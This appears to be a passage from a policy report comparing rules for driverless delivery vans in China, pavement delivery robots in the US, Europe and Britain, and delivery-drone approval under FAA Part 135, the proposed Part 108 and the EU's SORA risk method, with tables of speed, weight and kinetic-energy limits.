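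The size limit probably explains part of the gap between the Beijing and Qingdao approaches. A van that carries a ton can replace a courier company's driver between depot and neighbourhood, while a vehicle limited to 200 kg suits shorter trips. Qingdao's single set of citywide rules may also help, whereas Shenzhen's rules differ by district. But Neolix also chose Qingdao as a base for its service, so the growth there does not reflect the rules alone.

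Over 100 Chinese cities had pilots on public roads by June 2025, and a company that wants to cover the country must deal with all of them, which probably favours big companies. BCCCI's *Autonomous vehicles working in public service sector set to surge* (2026), a reposted China Daily article, reports that Zelos had 25,000 vans and Neolix 17,000 in early 2026, together about 89% of the national fleet of 47,000.

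### The 2027 safety standard and the missing national rule

China issued its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving on 30 July 2026. GB 44721-2026 takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers Level 3, where the system drives but a person must be ready to take over, and Level 4. According to Newsgd's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, which relays the industry ministry's account, manufacturers will have to manage safety throughout a product's life and test the product in simulation, on test fields and on roads. The ministry also expects a system to drive at least as safely as a qualified, attentive human driver.

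The standard applies to vehicle categories M (passenger) and N (goods). It almost certainly leaves out delivery vans that run on a city code. The ministry's summary does not mention these vans, but other rules support this reading. Pingshan's measures separate functional unmanned vehicles from conventional motor vehicles, and Shanghai's October 2026 measures for testing automated cars expressly exclude functional unmanned vehicles.

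Whether the standard applies depends on the vehicle's legal class, and it may cover even vehicles without a cab. In 2026 the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng launched a range of driverless vans with up to 60 cubic metres of space and loads of up to 13.6 tons. If a manufacturer seeks ordinary approval for such a van as a goods vehicle, the standard should apply.

The standard governs how manufacturers design and test automated driving systems. It does not open any road to delivery vans, so cities will still have to do that after it takes effect. The article that BCCCI reposted describes the standard as a new national regulation for Level 3 and 4 vehicles that will unify road access and accident liability from 1 July and is expected to remove the regional rules. The ministry's account doesn't support that.

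Even for the vehicles it covers, the standard may leave officials much discretion. Sidley's lawyers found the draft's Level 4 requirements brief and general, with few numerical tests. They pointed out that words like "reasonable" and "sufficient" matter more under type approval, because an official has to decide whether a model meets them before it can go on the road. Delivery vans would face the same difficulty if the government later extended the standard to them.

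China has no national rule yet for admitting functional unmanned vehicles, but a draft law would require one. In August 2026 the national legislature gave a first reading to a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on automated vehicles. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) explains that the chapter sets conditions for using public roads and makes the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations while the system is driving. The chapter defines an automated vehicle as a motor vehicle, and Article 103 would require departments of the State Council, China's cabinet, to write separate measures for functional unmanned vehicles. Public comment closed on 26 September, and the revision was still a draft in late November.

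China also has voluntary standards. In April 2026 the industry ministry issued a recommended standard on the scenarios that makers should use to test delivery vehicles in simulation. A month earlier, a Shanghai chamber of commerce for logistics published *快递物流低速无人车硬件安全技术要求*, on the hardware safety of low-speed parcel vehicles. Companies may ignore such standards unless a city adopts them. Hangzhou's draft guide does something similar by requiring vehicles to meet an industry group's standard as well as the city's own limits on size and weight.

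China's central government can also intervene without passing new laws. In April 2026, three ministries cited recent safety events and told local authorities to inspect their own road-testing programmes for automated vehicles (Xinhua, *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles*, 2026). The campaign was about connected cars, but many cities modelled their delivery-van rules on the same testing system.

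### European laws for pavement robots

No single EU permit lets a robot use pavements across the Union. EU law regulates the robot as a product, so a manufacturer that meets the machinery safety rules can sell it in every member state, but whether it may use the pavement depends on national traffic law. EU vehicle approval does not apply to most pavement robots, because it covers motor vehicles designed to go faster than 25 km/h and most of these robots move at walking pace. China's driverless delivery vans are in a similar position because they fall outside its M (passenger) and N (goods) vehicle categories.

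Estonia, where Starship has its engineering base, amended its Traffic Act in June 2017 to allow delivery robots on pavements throughout the country, a few months after Virginia passed its law. The act gave the robots their own legal class, so they did not have to be classified as pedestrians or cars.

Germany has relied on exemptions. When the parcel company Hermes tested Starship's robots in Hamburg in 2016, it needed special permission, and a person walked with each robot. A 2021 federal law allows Level 4 vehicles to drive without anyone on board in approved areas. The federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, and the state approves the area. Parliament wrote the law for motor vehicles on roads, so it suits vans much better than pavement robots.

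In France, an ordinance of August 2016 set up a general procedure for authorising trials of automated vehicles on public roads. The government still authorises each trial separately, but companies know in advance which procedure to follow, whereas applicants for a special exemption may not.

### Britain's trials and the call for a ban

Pavement robots in Britain operate under laws that long predate them. In England and Wales, section 72 of the Highway Act 1835 forbids driving carriages of any description on the footway. The section clearly covers a person riding an electric scooter, but it is less clear who, if anyone, "drives" a robot that steers itself. In practice, companies have started operating where the local council was willing to have them.

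In October 2026, Living Streets, a charity that campaigns for pedestrians, called for an outright ban on delivery robots on British pavements (Business Matters, *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread*, 2026). The charity counted seven towns and cities where robots already ran: Leeds, Barnsley, Milton Keynes, Sunderland, Reading, Bristol and Cambridge. London, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham were about to get them.

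Living Streets argued that the robots are a dangerous obstacle to pedestrians, above all disabled people, blind and partially sighted people, and families with small children. The charity said no laws governed their use and called for all robot deliveries to stop until there had been a proper debate. It cited a YouGov poll in which 60% of people in the UK said delivery robots should not be on pavements, and four in five thought they could cause problems for blind people and those with limited mobility. It did not give the poll's dates or sample size. Robots were in only seven places, so many respondents had probably never encountered one, and the poll is better evidence of what people expect than of what the robots do.

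The charity Living Streets said the government had neither taken part in the trials nor approved them. Simon Lightwood, answering for the Department for Transport in Parliament on 7 July, said that the robots operate "in partnership with the relevant local authority". Both statements can be true, because a council can agree to a scheme that the government has not approved. Lightwood also said that the government wanted to create "a clear, lawful route to market", which suggests that the current route is not fully clear.

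The government plans to use powers in the Regulating for Growth Bill to set up new trials. Local leaders would decide whether to hold one and how it should work. In a second answer, on 15 July, Lightwood promised to consult the public in detail before making any permanent regulations and said the trials would examine how the robots affect pedestrians, particularly the most vulnerable.

The delivery platform Deliveroo planned to start robot deliveries within weeks, without waiting for the bill. It would begin in Canary Wharf, in east London, and expand to Milton Keynes, Leeds, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham, all places where it said councils allow robots. Coco, which makes the robots and also operates in Los Angeles and Chicago, is talking to more councils and to the department.

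Deliveroo's chief executive, Miki Kuusi, told critics that fears are easy to think up on paper but that robots "blend in" once people see them on the streets. He may be right about most pedestrians, who often get used to new things on the pavement, but this is a poor answer to the charity's main complaint. Blind people cannot see the robots, and an object that blends in may be worse for them than one that stands out. Trials with disabled people are needed to settle this, and the department has at least said it wants to study the effect on them.

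### Local trials, national laws and exemptions

Yu and colleagues, like Zhong Weiping of the dealers' association, want local rules to come before a national law, so that lawmakers have evidence to work from. They also argue that competition between cities helps the industry. Some Chinese scholars they cite instead want national legislation as soon as possible, on the German model. Baidu and Huawei funded some of the research behind the article, and both companies gain from early permission to use roads.

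The argument about evidence is good in principle, but it depends on cities sharing their results. Beijing's measures require districts to tell residents where and when delivery vehicles will run, but don't require anyone to publish the quarterly reports. If cities keep their findings to themselves, the next one to write rules will learn little except which thresholds the others chose. That could explain why rules for 15 km/h delivery boxes and 45 km/h vans use the same thresholds of 240 hours and 1,000 km.

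Competition between cities can also weaken safety rules, because a city that wants a factory or a large fleet has a reason to require less testing. Its pedestrians and cyclists bear the harm from a bad rule, and they have no say in where the vans are made. But by letting cities set the rules, China has put tens of thousands of vans on the road, far more than any country that waited for a national law could have. A city can also correct a mistake without waiting for Beijing.

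Under a national law like Estonia's, companies follow one set of rules and towns do not need to write their own. This works well for a 35 kg robot at walking pace, because the risk is small and much the same everywhere, but less well for a one-ton van, whose safety depends on a particular city's traffic, cycle lanes and junctions. A national law also leaves cities less to decide, a drawback it shares with American preemption.

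Exemptions let an official assess one machine in one place and set conditions, such as the attendant required in Hamburg. They are a sensible way to begin with an unfamiliar machine, and a failed trial does not leave a bad law in place. However, the hundredth application takes about as much work as the first unless somebody turns the earlier decisions into a rule. Britain's council-by-council arrangements have the same weakness and offer less legal certainty, because a council's support does not settle whether the robot may lawfully be on the pavement.

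China needs national rules for delivery vans more than for pavement robots, since the two largest van makers operate across the country. The measures under Article 103 could sensibly set one technical test whose results every city accepts, while letting each city decide which roads the vans use and how many it admits. Yantai already does part of this by halving its testing requirement for equipment that another city has approved for commercial use. It still requires 120 hours or 500 km on its own streets, which is reasonable because a van that drives well in Qingdao has not yet been tested at Yantai's junctions.

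## Speed, weight and who gives way on the ground

Where robots are allowed on the street, lawmakers mostly regulate how they behave around people through limits on speed and weight and a rule on who must yield. The limits vary widely. Pennsylvania's weight limit for robots on the pavement is five and a half times that of Los Angeles, and its speed limit is more than twice as high.

### The limits side by side

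Pennsylvania's figures come from its vehicle code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, the state transport department's page for companies, gives the same figures. The Los Angeles figures are in LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021). The other figures come from state law and from the Chinese cities' trial measures and vehicle specifications.

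| Place | Top speed on pavement | Top speed on road | Maximum weight | Where allowed | Who yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 12 mph (19 km/h) | 25 mph (40 km/h) | 550 lb (250 kg) without cargo | Pavements, shoulders, and roads with a limit of 25 mph or less | Robot yields to, or safely goes round, pedestrians and cyclists in pedestrian areas |
| Virginia | 10 mph (16 km/h) | No separate figure | 500 lb (227 kg) without cargo | Pavements and crossings; the side of slow roads where there is no usable pavement | Robot yields to pedestrians or does not unreasonably interfere with them |
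| Washington State | 6 mph (10 km/h) | 6 mph (10 km/h) | Under 120 lb (54 kg) without cargo | Pavements and crossings; walkable roadsides where there is no usable pavement | Robot yields to pedestrians and cyclists |
| Los Angeles | 5 mph (8 km/h) | 15 mph (24 km/h) | 100 lb (45 kg) | Permitted areas, with limited road use where there is a pavement | No yielding clause, but robots must not impede pedestrians |
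| Beijing | Uses the cycle lane | 15 km/h | 750 kg, plus a 200 kg load | Approved roads, mostly in the cycle lane | Rules for bicycles and other non-motor vehicles |
| Longgang, Shenzhen | Uses the road | 45 km/h | No figure in the vehicle specifications | Approved city roads, but not expressways | General traffic law |
| Britain, Germany, France | No general figure | No general figure | No general figure | Where a council arrangement, exemption or trial authorisation allows | Settled case by case |

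The European row covers only pavement robots. Britain, Germany and France have no general speed or weight limits for them in national law, so the terms depend on the individual scheme.

Virginia's 2017 law covered robots of up to 50 lb, and in 2020 the legislature raised the limit to 500 lb, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's bill record, *SB758* (2020). The pavement speed limit stayed at 10 mph. Miami Today reported a limit of 8 mph for Miami Beach, between those of Washington State and Virginia.

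The first draft of Longgang district's rules capped vehicles' design speed at 45 km/h. After a commenter asked for looser limits, officials wrote in their published replies that the cap would apply to running speed instead, and that they could relax it for some areas. An inspector can check a vehicle's design speed once in a workshop, but checking its running speed requires data from the street.

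### Why weight and speed need a joint limit

A 50 kg robot moving at 6 km/h (1.67 metres per second) has about 69 joules of kinetic energy (½mv²), and a 75 kg adult walking at 5 km/h has about 72. At this size and speed, being hit by a robot is comparable to being walked into, although a robot is harder and lower to the ground.

The same sum for machines at their legal limits gives very different results:

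| Machine at the legal maximum | Energy |
|---|---|
| 50 kg robot at 6 km/h, for comparison | 69 J |
| Los Angeles, on the pavement | 113 J |
| Washington State | 196 J |
| Virginia in 2017 | 227 J |
| Virginia since 2020 | 2,270 J |
| Pennsylvania, on the pavement | 3,590 J |
| Beijing, fully loaded in the cycle lane | 8,250 J |
| Pennsylvania, on the road | 15,600 J |

The heaviest, fastest robot allowed on a Pennsylvania pavement has about 52 times the kinetic energy of the 50 kg robot. It is five times as heavy and a little over three times as fast, and kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. The American state weight figures also exclude cargo, so a loaded robot would have more energy. Longgang's specifications limit a van's length, width and height but not its weight, so they do not limit its energy.

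Separate limits on weight and speed let a manufacturer build a robot that reaches both. When Virginia raised its weight limit tenfold without changing its speed limit, the maximum kinetic energy also rose tenfold. A joint limit on weight and speed would make heavier robots go more slowly. If a state capped kinetic energy at 200 joules, roughly what Washington State's limits already imply, a robot weighing m kilograms could travel at up to √(400/m) metres per second. A 50 kg robot could do about 10 km/h, while a 250 kg robot would be limited to 4.6 km/h, a slow walk.

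An energy cap is not enough, since 200 joules would let a 5 kg robot travel at 32 km/h on a pavement. Kinetic energy also overstates the effect of weight in some collisions. If a robot hits somebody who is standing free and the two then move together, the impact energy is ½ × mM/(m + M) × v², where m is the robot's mass and M the person's. For a 75 kg person, this gives about 42 joules with the 50 kg robot and 830 with Pennsylvania's heaviest, a ratio of 20, while the ratio of the robots' kinetic energies is 52. Weight matters more when the person is against a wall or already on the ground, because they cannot move away with the machine.

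A faster robot needs more distance to stop. If its brakes slow it by 3 metres per second each second, it needs under half a metre from 6 km/h and nearly 5 metres from 12 mph, not counting the distance it travels before it detects the person. A pedestrian stepping out of a shop doorway may be closer than that. Counsel Stack's *Pennsylvania § 8518 (Equipment)* (2026) requires brakes that can stop a robot from 25 mph, but that does not help someone who appears two metres in front of it. The sensible rule for pavements is therefore a low top speed for every robot, with an energy cap that slows the heavy ones further.

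Chinese rules address the same danger through equipment requirements. Longgang's specifications call for sensors that reach at least 50 metres ahead and behind, which is four seconds of travel at 45 km/h. A van pulling away may gain no more than 5 km/h in its first four seconds, and no part that a person could touch may have sharp edges. Beijing's product requirements call for at least two kinds of sensor covering the two metres around the vehicle, so that it can still detect a cyclist alongside if one kind fails.

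### A pedestrian that must yield to pedestrians

American states commonly give a robot a pedestrian's rights and duties but require it to yield to people. The rights matter mainly in relation to drivers. In Virginia, a robot on a pavement or crossing has "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". City of Mercer Island's *Emerging from alley, driveway, or building* sets out a Washington State rule that a driver coming out of a driveway must yield to a robot just as to a person on foot. Treating robots as pedestrians saves lawmakers from writing new rules for every signal and crossing, and saves drivers from learning a separate rule for robots.

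Northwest News Network reported that Washington State's 2019 law requires robots to yield to pedestrians and bicycles. Pennsylvania's law is looser and lets a robot either yield to a person or "safely navigate around" them. PennDOT's page for applicants omits the second option and lists yielding as the requirement, so a company that follows the page will be more careful than the law requires.

Virginia's wording is looser still. A cyclist on a pavement there must yield to any pedestrian and give an audible signal before overtaking. A robot weighing up to 227 kg need only avoid unreasonable interference, and the clause in the Code of Virginia does not require it to make a sound. The lack of a signal matters most to blind people, who cannot see the robot coming.

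Pennsylvania adds exceptions that make its robots less like pedestrians. A robot must use the shoulder of the road where practicable, then the pavement, and only then the edge of the roadway, and it must travel in the same direction as traffic. This order keeps the fastest robots away from people on foot on roads that have a shoulder, but the city streets where restaurants send out meals, with their kerbs and parked cars, often have none.

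Beijing classes delivery vehicles with bicycles, and the 15 km/h limit in its trial measures also applies to electric bicycles and motorised wheelchairs in the cycle lane, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing to Introduce Changes to Regulations on Administration of Non-Motor Vehicles* (2025). Matching the limits makes sense because vehicles travelling in the same direction at similar speeds close on each other slowly. But delivery vehicles are much heavier. An electric bicycle and rider weighing 120 kg together have about 1,040 joules of kinetic energy at 15 km/h, an eighth of what a full delivery vehicle has at that speed.

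Classing delivery vehicles as bicycles also causes a problem at crossings. Beijing's revised rules, in force since May 2026, require riders to dismount before using a pedestrian crossing, but these vehicles have no rider.

### Where yielding fails

The yielding rule relies on a robot being able to get out of someone's way by stopping. This usually works on open pavement, because the person can walk round it. But a kerb ramp may be the only place where a wheelchair user can get on or off the pavement, so a robot that stops there to give way blocks the route.

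*Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened to a researcher who uses a wheelchair. A delivery robot stopped on a kerb ramp while she was crossing a road and kept her from getting back onto the pavement. After she described the encounter on Twitter, the company briefly took the robot out of public operation. Some people online accused her of whining, on the grounds that no car had hit her. A collision count would not have included the incident, because the robot touched nobody.

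In Los Angeles, LADOT forbids robots to wait at pavement corners, on crossings or kerb ramps, at bus stops, or anywhere else that would block an accessible route. Elsewhere in the city, a robot may stand idle for up to an hour before it counts as parked, and parking on the pavement is banned. Miami Beach sets the limit at 30 minutes, unless the robot is delivering or collecting an order. At a ramp, a ban on stopping is more useful than a general duty to yield, because companies can program the locations in advance and inspectors can see violations.

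A robot on a narrow pavement has no room to move aside. *Using Unsupervised Learning to Explore Robot-Pedestrian Interactions in Urban Environments* (Zug, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) includes a photograph of a test robot in the German town of Freiberg, on a stretch of pavement 1.2 metres wide beside a lorry, as somebody came out of a building. The robot is 67 cm wide, so it left 53 cm. A robot of Pennsylvania's maximum width, 32 inches or about 81 cm, would leave 39 cm. Few adults could pass comfortably and no wheelchair could, so the robot would have to reverse out or wait somewhere wider before entering. Neither Pennsylvania's nor Virginia's operating rules explicitly require either. Virginia forbids robots to block public rights-of-way, but that does not settle who should give way when a robot and a person block each other in a gap too small for both.

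If a robot stops halfway over a crossing to let people pass, the signal may change before it reaches the other side. The robot has a pedestrian's priority over turning cars, but it must give way to anyone walking towards it. The statutes do not specify how it should balance clearing the road against yielding to people, so the software developer decides.

A stalled robot cannot yield. LADOT gives a company two hours from the city's notice to deal with a broken or wrongly parked robot, so the robot can block the pavement for those two hours plus the time it takes someone to complain. Each robot must carry a telephone number and a sign in raised characters and Braille so that blind people can report it. They would have to find the robot by touch first, and some would walk into it.

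Rules for individual robots also barely cover what happens when several arrive together. Read literally, Pennsylvania's rules require two robots that meet on a pavement to give way to each other, because robots must yield to all pedestrians and the legal definition of "pedestrian" in PennDOT's *Bulletin No. 21-02* (2021) includes robots, though a court is unlikely to read them that way. Three robots queuing at a restaurant door can fill a pavement even if each obeys its speed limit. Beijing's measures direct officials to draw up guidance on the total number of delivery vehicles, and Los Angeles can create special zones where too many robots have gathered.

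### What happened when people met robots

Han and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities for 60 to 80 minutes each by video call. They showed the participants films and pictures of robots that differed in size, speed, manner of approach and number, including three travelling together. Participants felt they would have to compete with robots for space on the pavement. The team then interviewed eight robot specialists, four from companies and four from universities, and held four workshops that each paired a specialist with a disabled participant.

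The study is good evidence of what worries disabled people and why, but it cannot show how often problems occur. The participants were fairly young, averaging 32.5 years old, and were reacting to images on a screen. The specialists' testimony may be more useful to a regulator. They described companies that turned to accessibility only after something had gone wrong, which fits the short withdrawal after the kerb ramp incident. Both groups wanted accessibility built in from the start.

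Gehrke and colleagues (2023) recorded real encounters with robots using nine cameras on a university campus and analysed 201 interactions by hand. They measured post-encroachment time, the time between one party leaving a spot and the other reaching it. If a robot rolls over a spot one second after a cyclist clears it, the value is one second, and a shorter time means a nearer miss. Pedestrians changed their paths to avoid the robots, and the conflicts were potentially unsafe for cyclists in particular. The robots were legally required to give way, but people often did so instead. Campus paths are wider and their users younger than on most city streets, so the results probably understate the difficulty for an older person on a narrow pavement.

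Weinberg and colleagues observed a pilot project in an American city and interviewed people there. Stuck robots blocked part of the pavement, and dogs barked and lunged at them. Some passers-by helped stuck robots and others ignored them. Researchers in Estonia, where people freed robots from snow, asked whether it was right for delivery companies to depend on that unpaid help. Bhat and Zhao studied people with visual impairments who had encountered mobile service robots. These people considered the robots dangerous, largely because they could not predict what the robots would do next.

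The Freiberg team recorded encounters using cameras on the robot itself, which they steered by hand round a 2.2 km course in about an hour. Five of the 24 recorded runs were usable, and they yielded 987 interactions, or about three a minute. The software counted everyone the cameras picked up, including people who merely walked through the picture, so the total is not a count of conflicts. The researchers then dropped 201 cases in which the movement did not fit a straight line well enough. Those may have included the most important encounters, since a person who swerves round a robot does not walk in a straight line. The team concluded that they needed more information about the surroundings to tell dangerous encounters from harmless ones.

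Yielding to pedestrians slows deliveries. Tong and Simoni (2026), in *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots*, cite an earlier estimate that robots spend 30% of their travelling time waiting for pedestrians. They simulated robots among crowds in central Stockholm and compared the shortest route with routes chosen to allow for unpredictable delays. The routes that allowed for delays were more reliable, and they helped most with robots that were wide, slow or cautious, and in bad weather or heavy crowds. These simulated results suggest that companies have a commercial reason to keep robots that yield to pedestrians away from packed pavements. The same delays also give companies a reason to make their robots yield less, and a vague clause about unreasonable interference would do little to stop them.

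Los Angeles is better placed than most cities to push companies towards the first choice. Its rules let LADOT revise the speed limit in response to collision and injury data, and the department can send companies the boundaries of restricted zones through the data feed they must connect to. It could use the feed to close a 1.2-metre-wide pavement to robots or slow them near a hospital. To do so, it would need a map of pavement widths and reports of blocked ramps as well as collisions.

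## Permission to fly deliveries in the United States, Europe and China

A sidewalk robot mostly needs the consent of a city or state, but a delivery drone needs the consent of a national aviation authority because it shares airspace with helicopters and small planes. The American, European and Chinese authorities all examine the company, the aircraft and where it will fly, but they differ in which they examine most closely. As a result, the amount of work a company must repeat to add a neighbourhood also differs.

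### The American route through an airline certificate

The simplest permission to fly deliveries in the United States comes under Part 107, the 2016 rules for small commercial drones. A company may deliver parcels under these rules if the drone weighs less than 55 lb (25 kg), stays below 400 feet (122 m) and remains within the operator's sight.

A company must get approval under Part 135, the charter-airline rules, to carry other people's goods for payment beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment, Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026) calls this the only path until Part 108 takes effect.

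A drone delivery company first needs economic authority from the Department of Transportation and an air carrier certificate from the FAA, which reviews applications for the certificate in five phases. The FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* lists four kinds of certificate, from one that allows a single pilot to the standard certificate, which sets no limit on the size of the business. The basic certificate allows up to five pilots and five aircraft, which is too few for a delivery network, so drone delivery companies use the standard one.

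The company next needs exemptions from airline rules that assume a pilot on board, such as one that requires a flight manual in the aircraft. More importantly, federal flight rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, which nobody can do from a depot several kilometres away. The FAA grants the exemptions, with conditions, if it accepts the company's other method of avoiding collisions.

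Before each flight, the operator must pick alternate landing areas where few people are likely to be, such as farmland or woods, in case the flight goes wrong. The drone generally may not fly over open-air crowds or schools in session, and may cross roads but not follow them. It must stay at least 3 miles (4.8 km) from public runways unless the operator has made arrangements with the airport.

The last approval, a document called the operations specifications, allows the drones to fly and lists the areas where the company may deliver. The company must apply to amend it to add a delivery area or launch site or to change its hours. DoorDash has its certificate but not the approvals that follow it.

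Few companies have completed the process. The FAA issued its first approval in 2019. That September, UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone subsidiary, flew medical supplies across a hospital campus in Raleigh, North Carolina, under the first standard certificate, according to the FAA. Zipline, which began by flying blood to clinics in Rwanda, became the fourth drone carrier in June 2022. By July 2025 the FAA listed eight companies with certificates and permission to deliver, including Ameriflight, a long-established cargo airline. DoorDash's claim to be the eighth a year later therefore depends on how the companies are counted.

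### How noise sets the size of a launch site

Federal law requires the FAA to study the environmental effects of each approval. A study of one company's proposal typically took six to eight months and sometimes a year. The agency completed more than 20 of these studies between November 2021 and July 2025, and all of them found no significant impact.

On 28 July 2026 the FAA finished a single study meant to cover the whole country. A company whose plans fit within the study's limits can skip most of the individual review. The main limit is 1,150 deliveries a day from one launch site, averaged over a year. The most any company had proposed until then was 1,000.

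The figure comes entirely from noise. The FAA measures noise as a day-night average, a 24-hour mean that counts night flights as 10 decibels louder. It calls an increase significant if it adds at least 1.5 decibels and leaves a home at 65 or more. The hardest case is a home already at 63.5, perhaps near an airport. Decibels are logarithmic, so 59.7 decibels of drone noise would bring that home to the threshold:

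10 × log₁₀(10^6.35 + 10^5.97) ≈ 65.0

Under the FAA's definition, drones that contribute less than 59.7 decibels cannot cause a significant noise impact anywhere. The agency calculated that 1,150 deliveries a day over the same house by the loudest delivery drone in service would stay below that level. A company that uses the full allowance must keep its launch site 600 feet (183 m) from homes and other noise-sensitive places. Smaller operations can be closer, and a company with quieter drones can ask to fly more.

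An average understates how disturbing this kind of noise can be. Each delivery passes over twice, so 1,150 deliveries mean 2,300 flights. If they all fell between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., when the FAA expects most deliveries, a drone would pass about every 23 seconds. The agency thinks it highly unlikely that so many would cross one house, since companies vary their routes, but residents could find even much less traffic unbearable. The FAA tells companies that noise below the legal threshold can still bother people and advises them to respond to complaints.

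Some local work remains after the national study. Launch sites must be at least half a mile from historic properties whose setting matters. The FAA will also keep consulting state officials about historic buildings and wildlife officials about protected species until it has standing agreements with them.

### What Part 108 would change

Part 108 would replace the airline certificate with two kinds of approval designed for drones. FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes permits for lower-risk operations, which the agency could issue promptly, and certificates for larger or riskier ones, which it would examine in depth. The August 2025 proposal divides the country into five categories of population density, from remote land in Category 1 to the centres of big cities in Category 5. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) sets out the limits for deliveries:

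| | Permit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of drone and cargo | Up to 55 lb (25 kg) | Above 55 lb, up to 1,320 lb (599 kg) |
| Active aircraft | Up to 100 | More than 100 |
| Population density | Categories 1 to 3 | Also Categories 4 and 5 |
| Extra duties | No hazardous goods | Safety management system, FAA-accepted training programme, validation tests |

A company needs a certificate if it exceeds any one of the permit limits. Category 3 includes suburbs, and Supply Chain Dive reported that the FAA expects permit holders to deliver mostly to housing developments and single-family homes. A permit would therefore cover most of what American drone companies do today, and a fleet of 100 drones is large enough for a substantial business in one metropolitan area.

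Under the weight limit, whether a company needs a permit or a certificate would have little to do with the company's size. Wing's lighter drone weighs 14 lb (6.4 kg) fully loaded, and the Flytrex drones that Causey Aviation flies weigh about 34 lb, so both could fly under a permit. Amazon's MK30 weighs 83 lb and Zipline's newest delivery model 63 lb, so Amazon and Zipline would need certificates to fly even a few of these drones over a quiet suburb.

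Under both kinds of approval, a company would still need the FAA to approve its delivery area. It would have to mark the area's boundaries, estimate the number of daily flights, and show that it has radio coverage and a procedure for when it loses contact with a drone. Flights would stay at or below 400 feet and start from sites closed to the public.

The bigger change is in how the FAA would approve the aircraft. Traditionally the agency certifies an aircraft design itself. Under Part 108, a manufacturer would test its drone against standards that industry bodies write and the FAA accepts, then declare that the drone complies. This is cheaper and much faster, and it suits drones, which makers redesign every year or two. It also gives manufacturers a lot of influence over the tests their own products must pass. The FAA can refuse a weak standard, but officials would be under pressure not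 to, because a refusal would delay the whole industry.

Responsibility would move from the individual pilot to the company. Part 108 has no individual pilot certificate, and the company must make sure its staff are trained, according to the American law firm Pillsbury. A certificate holder would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who oversee the drones and step in when necessary. The Transportation Security Administration would vet these people, including by checking their fingerprints.

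According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* (2025), companies would also depend on data service providers, a new kind of business that would track drones and keep their planned routes apart. The FAA would license these providers under a companion rule, Part 146. A delivery company could supply the service itself or buy it.

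### A rule that keeps missing its dates

Congress ordered the rule in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 and gave the agency four months to propose it. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, almost a year late. The act requires the final rule within 16 months of the proposal, by 7 December 2026.

President Trump had tried to speed up the process with an executive order in June 2025 that allowed 240 days for a final rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring put the deadline at 1 February 2026, which is 240 days after the order, while another firm, DLA Piper, counted from the proposed rule and arrived at 2 April. The FAA missed both dates.

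Part of the delay came from the public's response. The proposal drew more than a million comments, compared with 241 on the FAA's environmental study (Federal Register, 2025). In January 2026 the agency reopened the comment period to ask again who should give way when a drone meets a crewed aircraft. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site that has followed the rule closely, blames the delay on this right-of-way provision rather than simply on slow officials.

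On 10 July 2026, the FAA sent the final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Its contents were not public at that point. The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The permit limits above therefore come from the proposal, and the final rule may change them.

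The FAA estimates that the first Part 108 deliveries will come one to two years after the rule is published. Manufacturers cannot declare that they meet the industry standards until those standards exist. Even if the rule is published in December 2026, companies will fly under Part 135 until late 2027 or 2028. A start-up must now choose between paying for an airline certificate it may need only briefly and waiting for a rule that has missed every deadline so far.

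### Europe's three categories

The European Union sorts drone flights by risk under Implementing Regulation 2019/947, which has applied since the end of 2020. Flights in the open category need no prior approval, but the drone must weigh under 25 kg, stay in sight and below 120 metres, and drop nothing. The certified category covers flights that are nearly as risky as those of crewed aircraft, such as carrying passengers. It also covers flights by large drones over crowds and flights carrying dangerous cargo that could seriously harm people on the ground.

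Ordinary deliveries fall into the specific category, between open and certified. They are too risky for the open category because the drone flies beyond the operator's sight, but carrying goods such as food does not require the certified category. The company describes one operation, assesses its risks and proposes ways to reduce them, and the national aviation authority decides whether to authorise it.

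Most companies use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts it as a way to comply with the regulation. SORA scores the danger to people on the ground and the danger to other aircraft, then combines the two scores into an assurance level from I to VI. Companies must produce more evidence at higher levels.

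### One suburban route through SORA

Suppose a company wants to fly meals 4 km from a shopping centre to a suburb with 2,000 residents per square kilometre. Its drone has a wingspan of 1.5 metres and a top speed of 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The scores below are based on version 2.5 of the method, which JARUS published in 2024.

The company finds its ground risk score in a table, using the drone's size and speed and the density of people below. A drone up to 3 metres wide and no faster than 35 metres per second scores 6 where density is between 500 and 5,000 people per square kilometre. Each tenfold increase in density adds one point, so the same flight over farmland with 20 people per square kilometre would score 4. The count includes people in a strip on either side of the route, where a failing drone might come down.

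The company can then take one point off the score by arguing that most residents are indoors and that their roofs would stop such a light drone. It can take off another by adding a parachute, if tests show that the parachute makes the impact less harmful. The final ground score is 4.

**Air risk** has four classes, from *a*, where the drone will hardly ever meet another aircraft, to *d*, around busy airports. Low flights over built-up areas in uncontrolled airspace normally start in class *c*, but the authority may accept class *b* if the company can show that few aircraft fly there. The class also determines how well the drone must detect and avoid other aircraft.

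**Assurance level.** The two results meet in a second table, of which this route needs three rows:

| Final ground score | Air risk class *b* | Air risk class *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | III | IV |
| 5 | IV | IV |
| 6 | V | V |

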